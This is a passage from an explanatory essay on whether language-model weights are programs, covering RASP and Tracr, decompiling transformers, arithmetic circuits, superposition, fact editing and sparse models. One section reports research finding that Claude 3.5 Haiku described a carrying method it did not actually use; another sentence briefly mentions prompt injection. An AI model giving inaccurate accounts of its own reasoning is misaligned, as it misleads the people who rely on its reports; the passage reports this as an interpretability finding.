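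Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, sums this up as "Prompts are now Programs", though he prefers a version of Software 3.0 that combines ordinary code with neural networks. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering*, objects that operating-system kernels, browsers, games and most business logic still run on ordinary code. That is a good objection to the idea that neural networks are replacing other software, but it doesn't settle whether a network's weights are a program.

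A trained language model is a program in the sense that its weights specify a computation. Once the code is fixed, they determine the probabilities the model outputs for any given prompt. But this is true of every possible set of weights, including random numbers, so we learn nothing from it about what training has produced. The proof that every language model is a Markov chain has the same limitation.

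Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped to start mechanistic interpretability, makes a more useful comparison, likening the weights to a compiled program, the network's design to the processor that runs it, and the internal activity to the computer's memory. Compiling turns readable source code into instructions for a processor, usually discarding the names and explanatory comments. Someone who has only the compiled file must work out from the instructions what the program does. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position, except that the weights never had source code. They can still ask whether somebody could write source code that fits.

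### A programming language for transformers

In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every operation works on all positions in the text at once. "Select" compares positions and picks out the pairs that match, as the scores in an attention head do. "Aggregate" then averages information over the selected positions. Other operations change the information at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A RASP program cannot loop until a condition is met, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

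The following program continues a repeated string. It is a simplified version of one that appears in Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*:

```
previous = aggregate(select(key=position, query=position, key == query-1), token)
answer   = aggregate(select(key=previous, query=token, key == query), token)
```

Suppose the text is "lamp seven gravel lamp seven", with one token per word, and each position can use only itself and earlier positions:

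| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token | lamp | seven | gravel | lamp | seven |
| previous | – | lamp | seven | gravel | lamp |
| answer | – | – | – | seven | gravel |

For each position, the first line selects the one just before it and copies its token into "previous". At position 5 the current token is "seven", so the second line selects positions where "previous" is "seven". Only position 3 qualifies, and its token is "gravel". The code follows the same procedure as an induction head. It works on a text of any length, as long as no word is followed by different words in different places.

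Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2023, compiles a RASP program, without any training, into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. Each variable, such as "previous", gets its own set of directions in the residual stream. Each select-and-aggregate pair becomes an attention head, and the operations on single positions become MLP layers. A transformer's weights can therefore be a program in the full sense, with an author, readable source code and a known purpose. Researchers use these models to test interpretability methods because they already know what algorithm each model runs. But Tracr does not show that training produces anything similar.

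### Turning trained weights back into code

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers, with one, two or four layers, on one task each, and then looked for a short RASP program that did the same thing as each trained network.

Their method begins by translating the network exactly into a program. Every route that information can take through the network becomes a separate variable, and the program refers to tokens and positions instead of uninterpretable vectors. The translation is exact only if a simpler, linear operation can replace layer normalisation, one of the network's scaling steps. The program also becomes far too long to read as the network grows. A network with one layer and four attention heads becomes a program of 56 lines, but one with four layers of four heads becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

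The rest of the method shortens the program by removing connections and checking that the output stays the same, then replacing tables of learned numbers with simple rules, such as "the key equals the query", wherever this makes no difference. Huang and colleagues counted the shortened program as a success if it matched the network's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. For finding the most frequent letter in a string, the programs for both networks above shrank to the same three lines: average the tokens, use the averages as scores, and choose the highest.

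They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150, to see which had learned a general procedure. The table counts the best network for each task:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Network still accurate on long inputs | Short program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 |

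The three failed algorithmic tasks were adding binary numbers, copying strings made of only two symbols, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

One of the recovered programs deals with brackets nested up to four deep. At each point in a string, it has to give the set of symbols that may come next. It averages over everything so far, which yields the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that begins every string. It then applies three rules:

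- An opening bracket may follow if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the share of the marker.
- A closing bracket may follow if there are more opening than closing brackets.
- The string may end if the two are equal.

After "((((", the shares are 4/5 for opening brackets, 0 for closing ones and 1/5 for the marker. Four times 1/5 is 4/5, which is not greater than 4/5, so a fifth opening bracket is not allowed. Averages alone would not reveal how many brackets there are, but the marker occurs exactly once, so the network can use its share as a unit, a method nobody gave it.

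Huang and colleagues argue that where decompilation fails, the network probably contains no short program. Their results support this only in part. For five of the formal languages, the network was right on all the long test inputs, but decompilation failed because the network depended on the original scaling step. One of these five networks handled brackets nested up to three deep, yet decompilation worked on the networks for depths of two, four and twelve. It would be strange if only the depth-three network had no simple procedure, so the method may have failed to find one that exists.

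Six other networks were almost perfect on inputs of the length they had trained on but poor on longer ones. Huang and colleagues looked for programs that matched these networks on just the shorter inputs. They succeeded with three networks and failed completely with the other three. Those three failures are better evidence that a network can be accurate without following any short program.

### One behaviour, many programs

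Even a successful decompilation may yield only one of several possible programs for a task. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks of identical design to copy strings without repeated tokens, changing only the random numbers used in training. They could decompile seven, and obtained three different programs.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, started with programs and made networks from them. They wrote six RASP programs to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 transformers, all at least 96% accurate. A user who saw only the answers could hardly have told the programs apart, but the networks' internal activity differed. On a similarity measure from 0 to 1,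 different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other and 0.01 with the counting programs.

The same happens with language models trained on ordinary text. Sun and Toneva cite earlier findings that GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of models, use different circuits to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Finding out which program a model follows therefore requires looking inside it. Sun and Toneva also cite a 2025 result that a single circuit can fit several algorithms. This is less of a problem than it sounds, since different source files can also compile to identical instructions for the processor. But it means that a recovered program is one good description of the weights and may not be the only one.

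It is doubtful how much of this carries over to large models. Huang and colleagues trained each network on a single task with an exact right answer, whereas a language model learns grammar, geography and thousands of other things at once. Their method also relies on a way of representing positions that most current models no longer use. By their formula, the initial translation of a network with Instella-MoE's 27 layers and 16 heads per layer would be a program of roughly 10⁸¹ lines. The method doesn't write out every line, but it still has to find the few that matter.

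Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program. They find it more plausible that a model contains short programs for particular tasks. They point to induction heads, which exist in real language models and match the two-line program above.

### How much a model can compute in one pass

A program in an ordinary programming language can loop for as long as a problem requires, but a transformer can't do this while producing a single token, because every token goes through the same number of layers however hard the problem is. A layer can do many operations in parallel, such as comparing the current token with thousands of earlier ones. But any step that needs the result of another step has to come later in the network, which is why induction heads normally need two layers.

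In a shell game, someone hides a ball under a cup and then repeatedly swaps two cups. With two cups there is a shortcut, because the ball is back where it started if the number of swaps is even. No such shortcut is known for five cups. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but a longer list of swaps would still take more rounds.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a logic built around the words "all", "some" and "most" can express everything that a transformer with limited numerical precision computes in one pass. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no formula in this logic solves the game with five cups for lists of every length. A transformer can still solve the game for short lists, and with more layers it can handle longer ones.

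A transformer may also fail to learn a task that transformers can do in principle. The game with two cups is the same problem as deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak designed a transformer by hand that solves it. The best network that Huang and colleagues trained on this task was right 94% of the time on the lengths it had trained on, but only 63% on strings of 101 to 150 symbols, where guessing would be right about half the time.

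A model can get around the limit on layers by writing out intermediate steps. After each swap, it can write down which cup the ball is under. It needs only that position and the next swap to work out the next position, so it can follow 100 swaps in 100 easy passes. The written position works like a variable that a program updates in a loop. Theorists have proved that a suitable transformer with unlimited room to write can carry out any computation that a computer can. In 2025, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues extended this result to the softmax attention that real models use.

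A real model has a limited context window, just as a real computer has limited memory. They differ more in reliability. A model that got each step right 99.9% of the time and didn't correct its errors would complete 100 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but would almost never complete 10,000. The proofs show which computations some set of weights could carry out, but training may not find those weights.

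### Does it matter that nobody wrote it?

The most common objection to calling the weights a program is that no person wrote them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contrasts a language model with a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because a programmer added that function. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can explain precisely why it chooses one word over another. Amodei repeats Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares developers to people growing a plant, who choose the species and put up a trellis but cannot predict or easily explain the plant's exact shape.

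This explains why the weights are so hard to read, but it does not show that they are not a program. Compilers produce machine code, and Trencseni observes that AI assistants already help with nearly every change that programmers make to ordinary software, but the results are still software. Huang and colleagues' networks also "grew", and some of them turned out to follow three or four lines of clear code. Olah can consistently compare weights both to a compiled program and to something grown, because the first comparison is about what the weights do and the second is about where they came from.

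The lack of a specification is a more serious difference. A programmer can state exactly what a sorting function should do: its output must contain the same items as its input, in order. She can then test the function against this statement, or even prove that the function satisfies it. For most of what people ask language models to do, such as writing a good summary, nobody has a complete statement of what counts as correct.

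If the training data are a model's specification, as a supporter of Software 2.0 could argue, they specify the right answers only for the examples they contain. Huang and colleagues trained two networks to count up from one number to another. Both were right every time on inputs of up to 50 tokens, so they met the specification equally well. On inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, one was right 99% of the time and the other was never right.

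Decompilation can partly help with this. Anyone can check whether a few lines of RASP correctly sort lists of any length. But a decompilation counts as successful even if the recovered program agrees with the network on only 90% of inputs, so proving the program correct would not prove the network correct.

Critics also argue that language models do things that are difficult or impossible to do with code, such as summarising a text. Taken literally, this is wrong, because every language model runs as ordinary code. Karpathy's 200 lines of Python and a file of suitable weights could summarise a text, though slowly. The critics can fairly claim that nobody knows how to write a good summariser by hand, which amounts to saying that training, not people, produced the weights.

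### Code and data in the same place

The critics are more convincing when they say that models mix code and data. Ordinary computers also keep both in the same memory, but programmers separate them. If a state moved its capital, a programmer could change one database entry without touching the procedure that looks up capitals. In a language model, both the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas and the steps that retrieve it come from the same matrices of numbers. Researchers can sometimes trace the two separately, as in the Dallas experiment, but engineers have no separate file of facts to correct. For the same reason, nobody could simply delete the censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights.

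A prompt is like a program in that it determines which of many tasks the model carries out while its weights stay the same. The main weakness of the comparison is that English, unlike a programming language, has no rules that fix what each instruction means. An interpreter that broke such rules would count as faulty. A model's accuracy can also depend on how familiar the request is. For example, o1 did not always sort a list as reliably in reverse alphabetical order as in alphabetical order, whereas Python does.

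A Python program that reads an email will not treat its contents as new instructions unless the programmer has made a mistake. A language model receives the email and the request to summarise it as one sequence of tokens. Developers add markers to show where each part begins, but how well the model distinguishes the parts depends on its training. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in the text, a technique known as prompt injection.

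## Do the procedures inside a model resemble code a programmer would write?

Most people know how a programmer could write out the addition of 36 and 59, because schools teach the same method. In Python, `%` gives the remainder of a division and `//` gives the result without the remainder:

```
ones   = a % 10 + b % 10             # 6 + 9 = 15
carry  = ones // 10                  # 1
tens   = a // 10 + b // 10 + carry   # 3 + 5 + 1 = 9
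answer = 10 * tens + ones % 10       # 95
```

To add 36 and 59, a programmer would type `a + b`, and the processor would do the carrying in binary. Claude 3.5 Haiku also answers 95, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses a different procedure internally.

### Two paths to 95

To label the features involved, they recorded how each one responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some features respond to exact last digits and others to rough sizes. The attribution graph for 36 + 59, which simplifies what the model does, has two paths that run side by side:

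- On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92".
- On the exact path, a feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to "the sum ends in 5".

Together, the two results make 95 the most likely answer. The features in the middle of each path work like entries in a lookup table. For single digits, the model has memorised the addition table, as many people have.

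The graph has no carry step. The Python version can't get the tens digit right until it has determined that 6 + 9 is more than 9. The model instead gets the tens digit from an estimate of the whole sum, so the estimate has to be close enough. If we assume for simplicity that the model picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate, then an estimate of 92 gives 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. An estimate of 89 would give 85, which is wrong by ten. The school method can't make this kind of error because it doesn't use an estimate.

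### Dating a journal volume

The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model predicts the year that follows "Polymer, 36, 837" in a citation. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. The graph for this prediction contains five recognisable features from the simple sums and others that represent when the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

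The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of 38 or 39 minutes began at minute 6 and the model had to predict that it would end at minute 45.

The model reuses its addition features in different contexts, much as a good programmer writes a function once and calls it from many places. It can also use the result as an intermediate step. Given the Python line `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, it correctly continues with 27. Its features for 4 + 5 push it towards writing "9", but other features detect that a multiplication remains, and the 9 feeds into later steps. A function in a program would only return 9 to the line that called it, whereas these features also push the model to give 9 as its final answer unless something else in the model suppresses it. Nobody has yet worked out how the model detects that a citation calls for addition.

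### What the model says it did

The researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When they drew the graph for the prompt in which it first gave the answer, they found the same features as before. The model had therefore described a correct way to add that it had not used.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying. It learned to add through changes to its weights that improved its predictions. A comment in a program can also misdescribe the code if the code has changed since the comment was written, but the comment was based on an earlier version of that code.

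We should therefore be careful about asking a model how it reached an answer. In this test, the model explained its answer only after giving it. The case is different when a model writes out its steps before it answers, since it can use the earlier steps to work out later ones.

### A bag of heuristics

The evidence for the two paths in Haiku comes from a few prompts to one model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four open models. To see which neurons mattered to the answer, they replaced individual neurons' activity with their activity on a different problem. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to explain most of the model's performance.

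Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, those numbers include the right answer, 158, and 30 wrong ones. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 165, and a third raises the scores of numbers ending in 8. No single neuron identifies the answer, but 158 is the only number whose score all three raise. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", because the rules are separate and their order doesn't matter.

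The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to types of rule, such as ranges, remainders and patterns of digits. The model's accuracy was 95% before any neurons were switched off. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that the rule covers, and by less on other problems. The drop was only partial because other rules still supported the right answer.

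This also makes mistakes hard to debug. The model had plenty of relevant neurons on the problems it got wrong, but on average they raised the score of the right answer slightly less than on the problems it got right. A programmer looking for the faulty line would find hundreds of small contributions whose total was slightly too low.

### Rotations on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, and described the process as something much closer to an algorithm. They found that the models represent a number $a$ partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on several circles:

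$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots\right]^{\top}$$

The matrix $C$ places these values within the model's much longer vector. The periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with a period of 10, numbers with the same last digit have the same position. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the period-10 circle each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, the same direction as 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. On the period-100 circle each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, after earlier work on small networks.

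In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test whether the model uses the helix, the experimenters gave it a sum with a different first number, then replaced its activity for that number with the activity their formula predicts for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21. Using the model's real activity for the original number raised it by 8.34, and using a formula with powers of $a$ instead of circles raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

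### Do the two accounts conflict?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents them as opposing views, but I think they mostly describe the same process at different scales. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the input to an important neuron usually rises and falls in a wave as the numbers change. A neuron that is active only near the top of its wave will look like a heuristic. If the wave has a period of 10 and peaks at 5, the neuron responds to sums ending in 5 or a neighbouring digit. If the period is 100, it responds to a range of sums, and if the period is 2, it detects even numbers. Haiku's exact and rough paths could also correspond to short and long periods, though nobody has shown that they do.

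*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) supports this reading. It identifies 28 addition neurons, 0.2% of one layer of a Llama model, and finds that they fall into groups by the period of their waves. The model also uses ordinary addition for hours, months and weekdays. For example, it can find the month five months after October by adding 10 and 5 to get 15, then converting 15 to March. The neurons with a period of 100 matter only for plain sums, presumably because months and weekdays never involve numbers that large.

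The accounts do differ on whether the process should be called an algorithm, and the evidence doesn't settle this. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a+b$. They suspect the models use trigonometric identities, but a large set of heuristics could produce the same result. They also acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods working together, and the sum's helix explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B than of the other two models. Accuracy is weak evidence either way. GPT-J got 80.5% of two-number sums below 100 + 100 right, which is poor for an algorithm, but a noisy version of a correct algorithm would also make mistakes.

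Some models may be closer to the school method. *Addition in Four Movements* cites work on 7-billion-weight versions of LLaMA that found separate stages for adding columns and passing on carries. A model that splits each number into several tokens needs some equivalent of a carry for long sums. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account of ten-digit addition in which the carry is a noisy signal, whereas a program's carry is always exactly 0 or 1. If noise pushes the signal over the boundary between two digits, one digit of the answer is off by one.

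### The clock and the pizza

The small networks that learned to copy strings did not all learn the same program, and networks that learn arithmetic can also differ. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. The transformers learned the equivalent for a 59-hour clock.

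Both kinds of network placed the numbers around a circle. A standard transformer then added the angles, as in the Clock algorithm. This requires it to multiply values from the two inputs, because

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

and attention provides a way to multiply. When the researchers fixed the attention weights so that every position counted equally, the network learned something else. It took the point halfway between the two numbers. With $w$ for the angle between neighbouring numbers, this point is

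$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The part in brackets depends only on the sum. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 7 and 6 all add up to 1, so the halfway points of these pairs lie on one line through the centre. The network has to find which line the point is closest to, like naming a slice of a pizza. For this it needs absolute values, which an MLP layer can easily compute, instead of the multiplication.

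The pizza method fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the two sums differ. The networks compensated by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another. The pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with only one of its circles and 91.4% of the time with three.

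Zhong and colleagues could distinguish the two kinds of network because the pizza network is less confident when the numbers are far apart on the circle, as the factor in front of the brackets predicts. They also gradually varied the strength of attention and found sharp switches between the two methods. Some networks used both methods at once, and others used neither.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) replies that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more general algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks do this approximately, using sets of numbers that lie close together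 on some circle.

Both papers can be right, because whether two programs count as the same depends on how much detail matters. Two programmers may, for example, implement the same search algorithm with different data structures. The detail matters here if you want to predict which sums a model will get wrong, since only the pizza method has trouble with opposite numbers.

### When different networks learn the same thing

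The patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear in many models, but they may not reflect something every network learns about arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found them in transformers, in networks of other designs and in much older methods for turning words into vectors. They also found them without using a model, in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People write round numbers more often than others, which is probably enough to produce a pattern that repeats every ten.

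A period-10 pattern in a network's number vectors therefore doesn't show that the network can use it. Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens and checked whether a simple probe could read a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer. It scored about 0 for an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, even though the LSTM had a stronger period-10 pattern. The pattern was too small compared with the variation among numbers that share a last digit. When the researchers gave the LSTM residual connections, which let each layer add to a running total as transformers do, it also learned structure that the probe could use.

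The training text mattered as well. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in it with a random one, while keeping each number as common as before, the pattern remained but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. The words and other numbers that appear near a number seem to give a model information about its digits that frequency alone does not.

They also trained transformers only on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, which the software splits into tokens of up to three digits, the networks ended up with the same structure every time. With three-digit numbers, each a single token, the result varied with the random starting point, and one network never learned to add new pairs. So what networks learn depends partly on how software splits the digits, which has nothing to do with arithmetic. This weakens claims that rest only on finding a periodic pattern. It doesn't undermine the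 helix, because Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the helix and saw the answer change.

### Three concepts in two neurons

In the Python code for 36 + 59, `carry` has its own name and place in memory, but a concept in a model usually has no single place of its own. Researchers think this is partly due to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts. It can give each concept a direction, with the three directions spread evenly around a circle:

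| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| ends in 5 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| rabbit | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the activity by the concept's row, adds up the results and treats negative totals as zero. If only "Texas" is active, the activity is (1, 0). The totals are 1 for "Texas" and −0.5 for each of the others, so the layer detects only "Texas". If "Texas" and "ends in 5" are both active, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the layer detects both at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and the layer detects nothing. The arrangement works as long as the three concepts rarely occur together, which is probably true of Texas, numbers ending in 5 and rabbits.

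This network would be hard to read like code. Neuron 1 has a value of −0.5 for both "ends in 5" and "rabbit", so you can't tell from its value which concept is present. Changing the weights that feed it would affect all three concepts. A real layer has thousands of neurons and can represent many more concepts with only slight overlaps. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight can also take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

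So no single weight or neuron corresponds to a line such as `carry = ones // 10`.

### Editing a fact

If Texas moved its capital to Houston, an engineer might look for the part of the model that stores "Austin" and change it. Researchers have tried to locate facts by changing the activity of different components and seeing which ones affect the answer. Many then test the result by editing the component they identified. If the model now answers "Houston", that component seems to be where the fact was stored.

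*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains why successful edits can mislead. A successful edit does not show that the change had to be made at that location, or that the location was the best one. Nor does it show that edits work better where the evidence for storage is stronger.

The same problem would arise with an ordinary program. A programmer could correct the entry for Texas in the database, or she could add a line just before the output that replaces "Austin" with "Houston". Both changes give the right answer to this question. But the second would also change the answer to "Where is the University of Texas's main campus?", and other code would still find Austin in the database. The programmer can check the code to see which change she made, but an engineer who edits a model has to work it out from how the edited model answers related questions.

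Haiku, for instance, seems to link "Dallas" to "Austin" both directly and through "Texas". Editing one route might leave the other intact.

### Where a model keeps Alice and Bob

A program that keeps track of characters in a story might store `alice.height = "tall"` and `bob.manner = "cool"`, and any later line can look up either value by name. A language model given the text "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." has no named variables, but it still has to store which character is tall.

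In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) investigated how Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, keeps track of different characters' traits. They gave it 10,000 lists of eight characters, each described in four sentences that implied a trait such as "brave", and trained probes to read the traits from the model's activity. If Alice came just before Bob in a list, the probes could read both characters' traits at the words about Bob. The model uses different directions for the current and previous characters' traits, so "the current person is tall" and "the previous person is tall" are separate patterns, which Bogdan and Lindsey call slots. Traits from further back were harder to read, except those of the first character in the list.

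The slots are relative, like "this one" and "the last one", so Bob moves from the first to the second when Carol comes along. A programmer could write code that works this way, but she would expect to be able to read both slots for any purpose, which the model can't do. The experimenters tested what the model uses by transplanting activity from altered versions of a list. Changing the previous-person slot at Bob's words affected the answer when the question was who came after Alice. When the question was whether anyone was tall, changing the activity at Alice's words affected the answer, but changing the copy of her trait at Bob's words had almost no effect. A probe could read that copy, but the model did not use it for that question.

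This limit may explain why some models misread sentences that people find easy. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.", a model has to attach two facts to the single word "food". Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing when asked who did what, and a much larger Qwen model and DeepSeek-R1 also made regular mistakes. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence, so the vocabulary wasn't the problem. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each fact can attach to a different name.

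Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly got the difficult sentences right, so the weakness isn't inherent to language models. Because outsiders can't examine those two models' weights, nobody has shown how they avoid it.

### Training a model to be readable

Training could arrange the weights of all the models so far in whatever way improved their predictions, however confusing the result. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to change this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a computation can't easily be spread across many neurons, so superposition becomes less useful.

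They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. To check that the models relied on these circuits, the researchers also removed only the circuits, and the models then did badly.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has nine connections, and one can describe it in full:

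1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head at the end of the text uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

One circuit finds the opening mark, checks its type and prints the same type, which is close to what a programmer would write. Another circuit keeps track of whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a piece of text. It copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns the value, and later uses the name to look the value up, which is roughly what named variables are for.

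A third circuit is just as readable but much less like ordinary code. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, a programmer would keep a counter, adding 1 for every opening bracket and subtracting 1 for every closing one. The model instead averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average, and when they made a nested list long enough, the model left out the second bracket. It also wrote one bracket too many after a comment with unmatched opening brackets. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so those models may use a similar method.

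*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models have an identifiable function, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and use as ordinary models of the same ability. For a given number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits easier to read but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Instella-MoE, which is not large by current standards, has 16 billion. The researchers doubt that sparse models will ever match the best ordinary ones.

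They have also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained a sparse model to match an ordinary model they had already trained, along with a translation between the two models' internal activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where it should have written a double one. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests involved networks of only four layers. Even in the sparse models, circuits for harder tasks spread some concepts over several neurons that also did other work.

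## Does a match with brain recordings show that models work like brains?

The brain can seem a better comparison for a language model than a computer program, because researchers seldom find anything inside a model that looks like hand-written code. Neural networks began as a simplified picture of nerve cells. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described an idealised cell that fires when enough of its inputs are active, and showed that networks of such cells can compute logical functions. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, could also learn, by changing the strengths of its connections when it made a mistake. Units in a transformer's MLP layers still add up weighted inputs and put the total through a simple function.

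Another reason for the comparison is that brains may also predict what comes next. *Language Processing as Cue Integration* describes a classic model of vision by Rao and Ballard, in which higher areas of the brain send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower ones send back only the error. Other theorists extended this idea, called predictive coding, to language. They point to an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word begins, which is larger when the word is unexpected. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* accepts this as evidence of prediction, but argues that people probably also work out how a word fits after it arrives.

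### How to calculate a brain score

To compare a language model with a brain directly, researchers use a brain encoding model, which works like this:

1. People read or listen to a text while a machine records activity at many places in their brains. In functional MRI (fMRI), these places are voxels, small cubes of tissue in which a scanner measures changes in blood oxygen.
2. The researchers run the same text through a language model and save the vectors from one of its layers. GPT-2 XL, a popular choice, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers.
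3. Using most of the text, they fit a regression for each voxel. It finds the 1,600 weights that best turn the model's vector into an estimate of the voxel's activity.
4. They keep these weights fixed, predict the activity for the rest of the text, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and the recorded activity.
5. They divide the result by the noise ceiling, the best correlation that such noisy recordings allow.

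With $x$ for the model's vector and $y_v$ for the activity of voxel $v$, the prediction and the score are

$$\hat{y}_v = \sum_{i=1}^{1600} w_{v,i}\,x_i \qquad\qquad \text{brain score} = \frac{\text{correlation}(\hat{y}_v,\, y_v)}{\text{noise ceiling}}$$

Researchers can estimate the ceiling by predicting one person's recordings from other people's. If the ceiling is a correlation of 0.32, a model that reaches it gets a score of 100%, even though its predictions account for only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings (0.32² ≈ 0.10). Like a probe, the regression is separate from the language model, and researchers choose the regression's weights to make the match as good as possible.

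### The strongest matches

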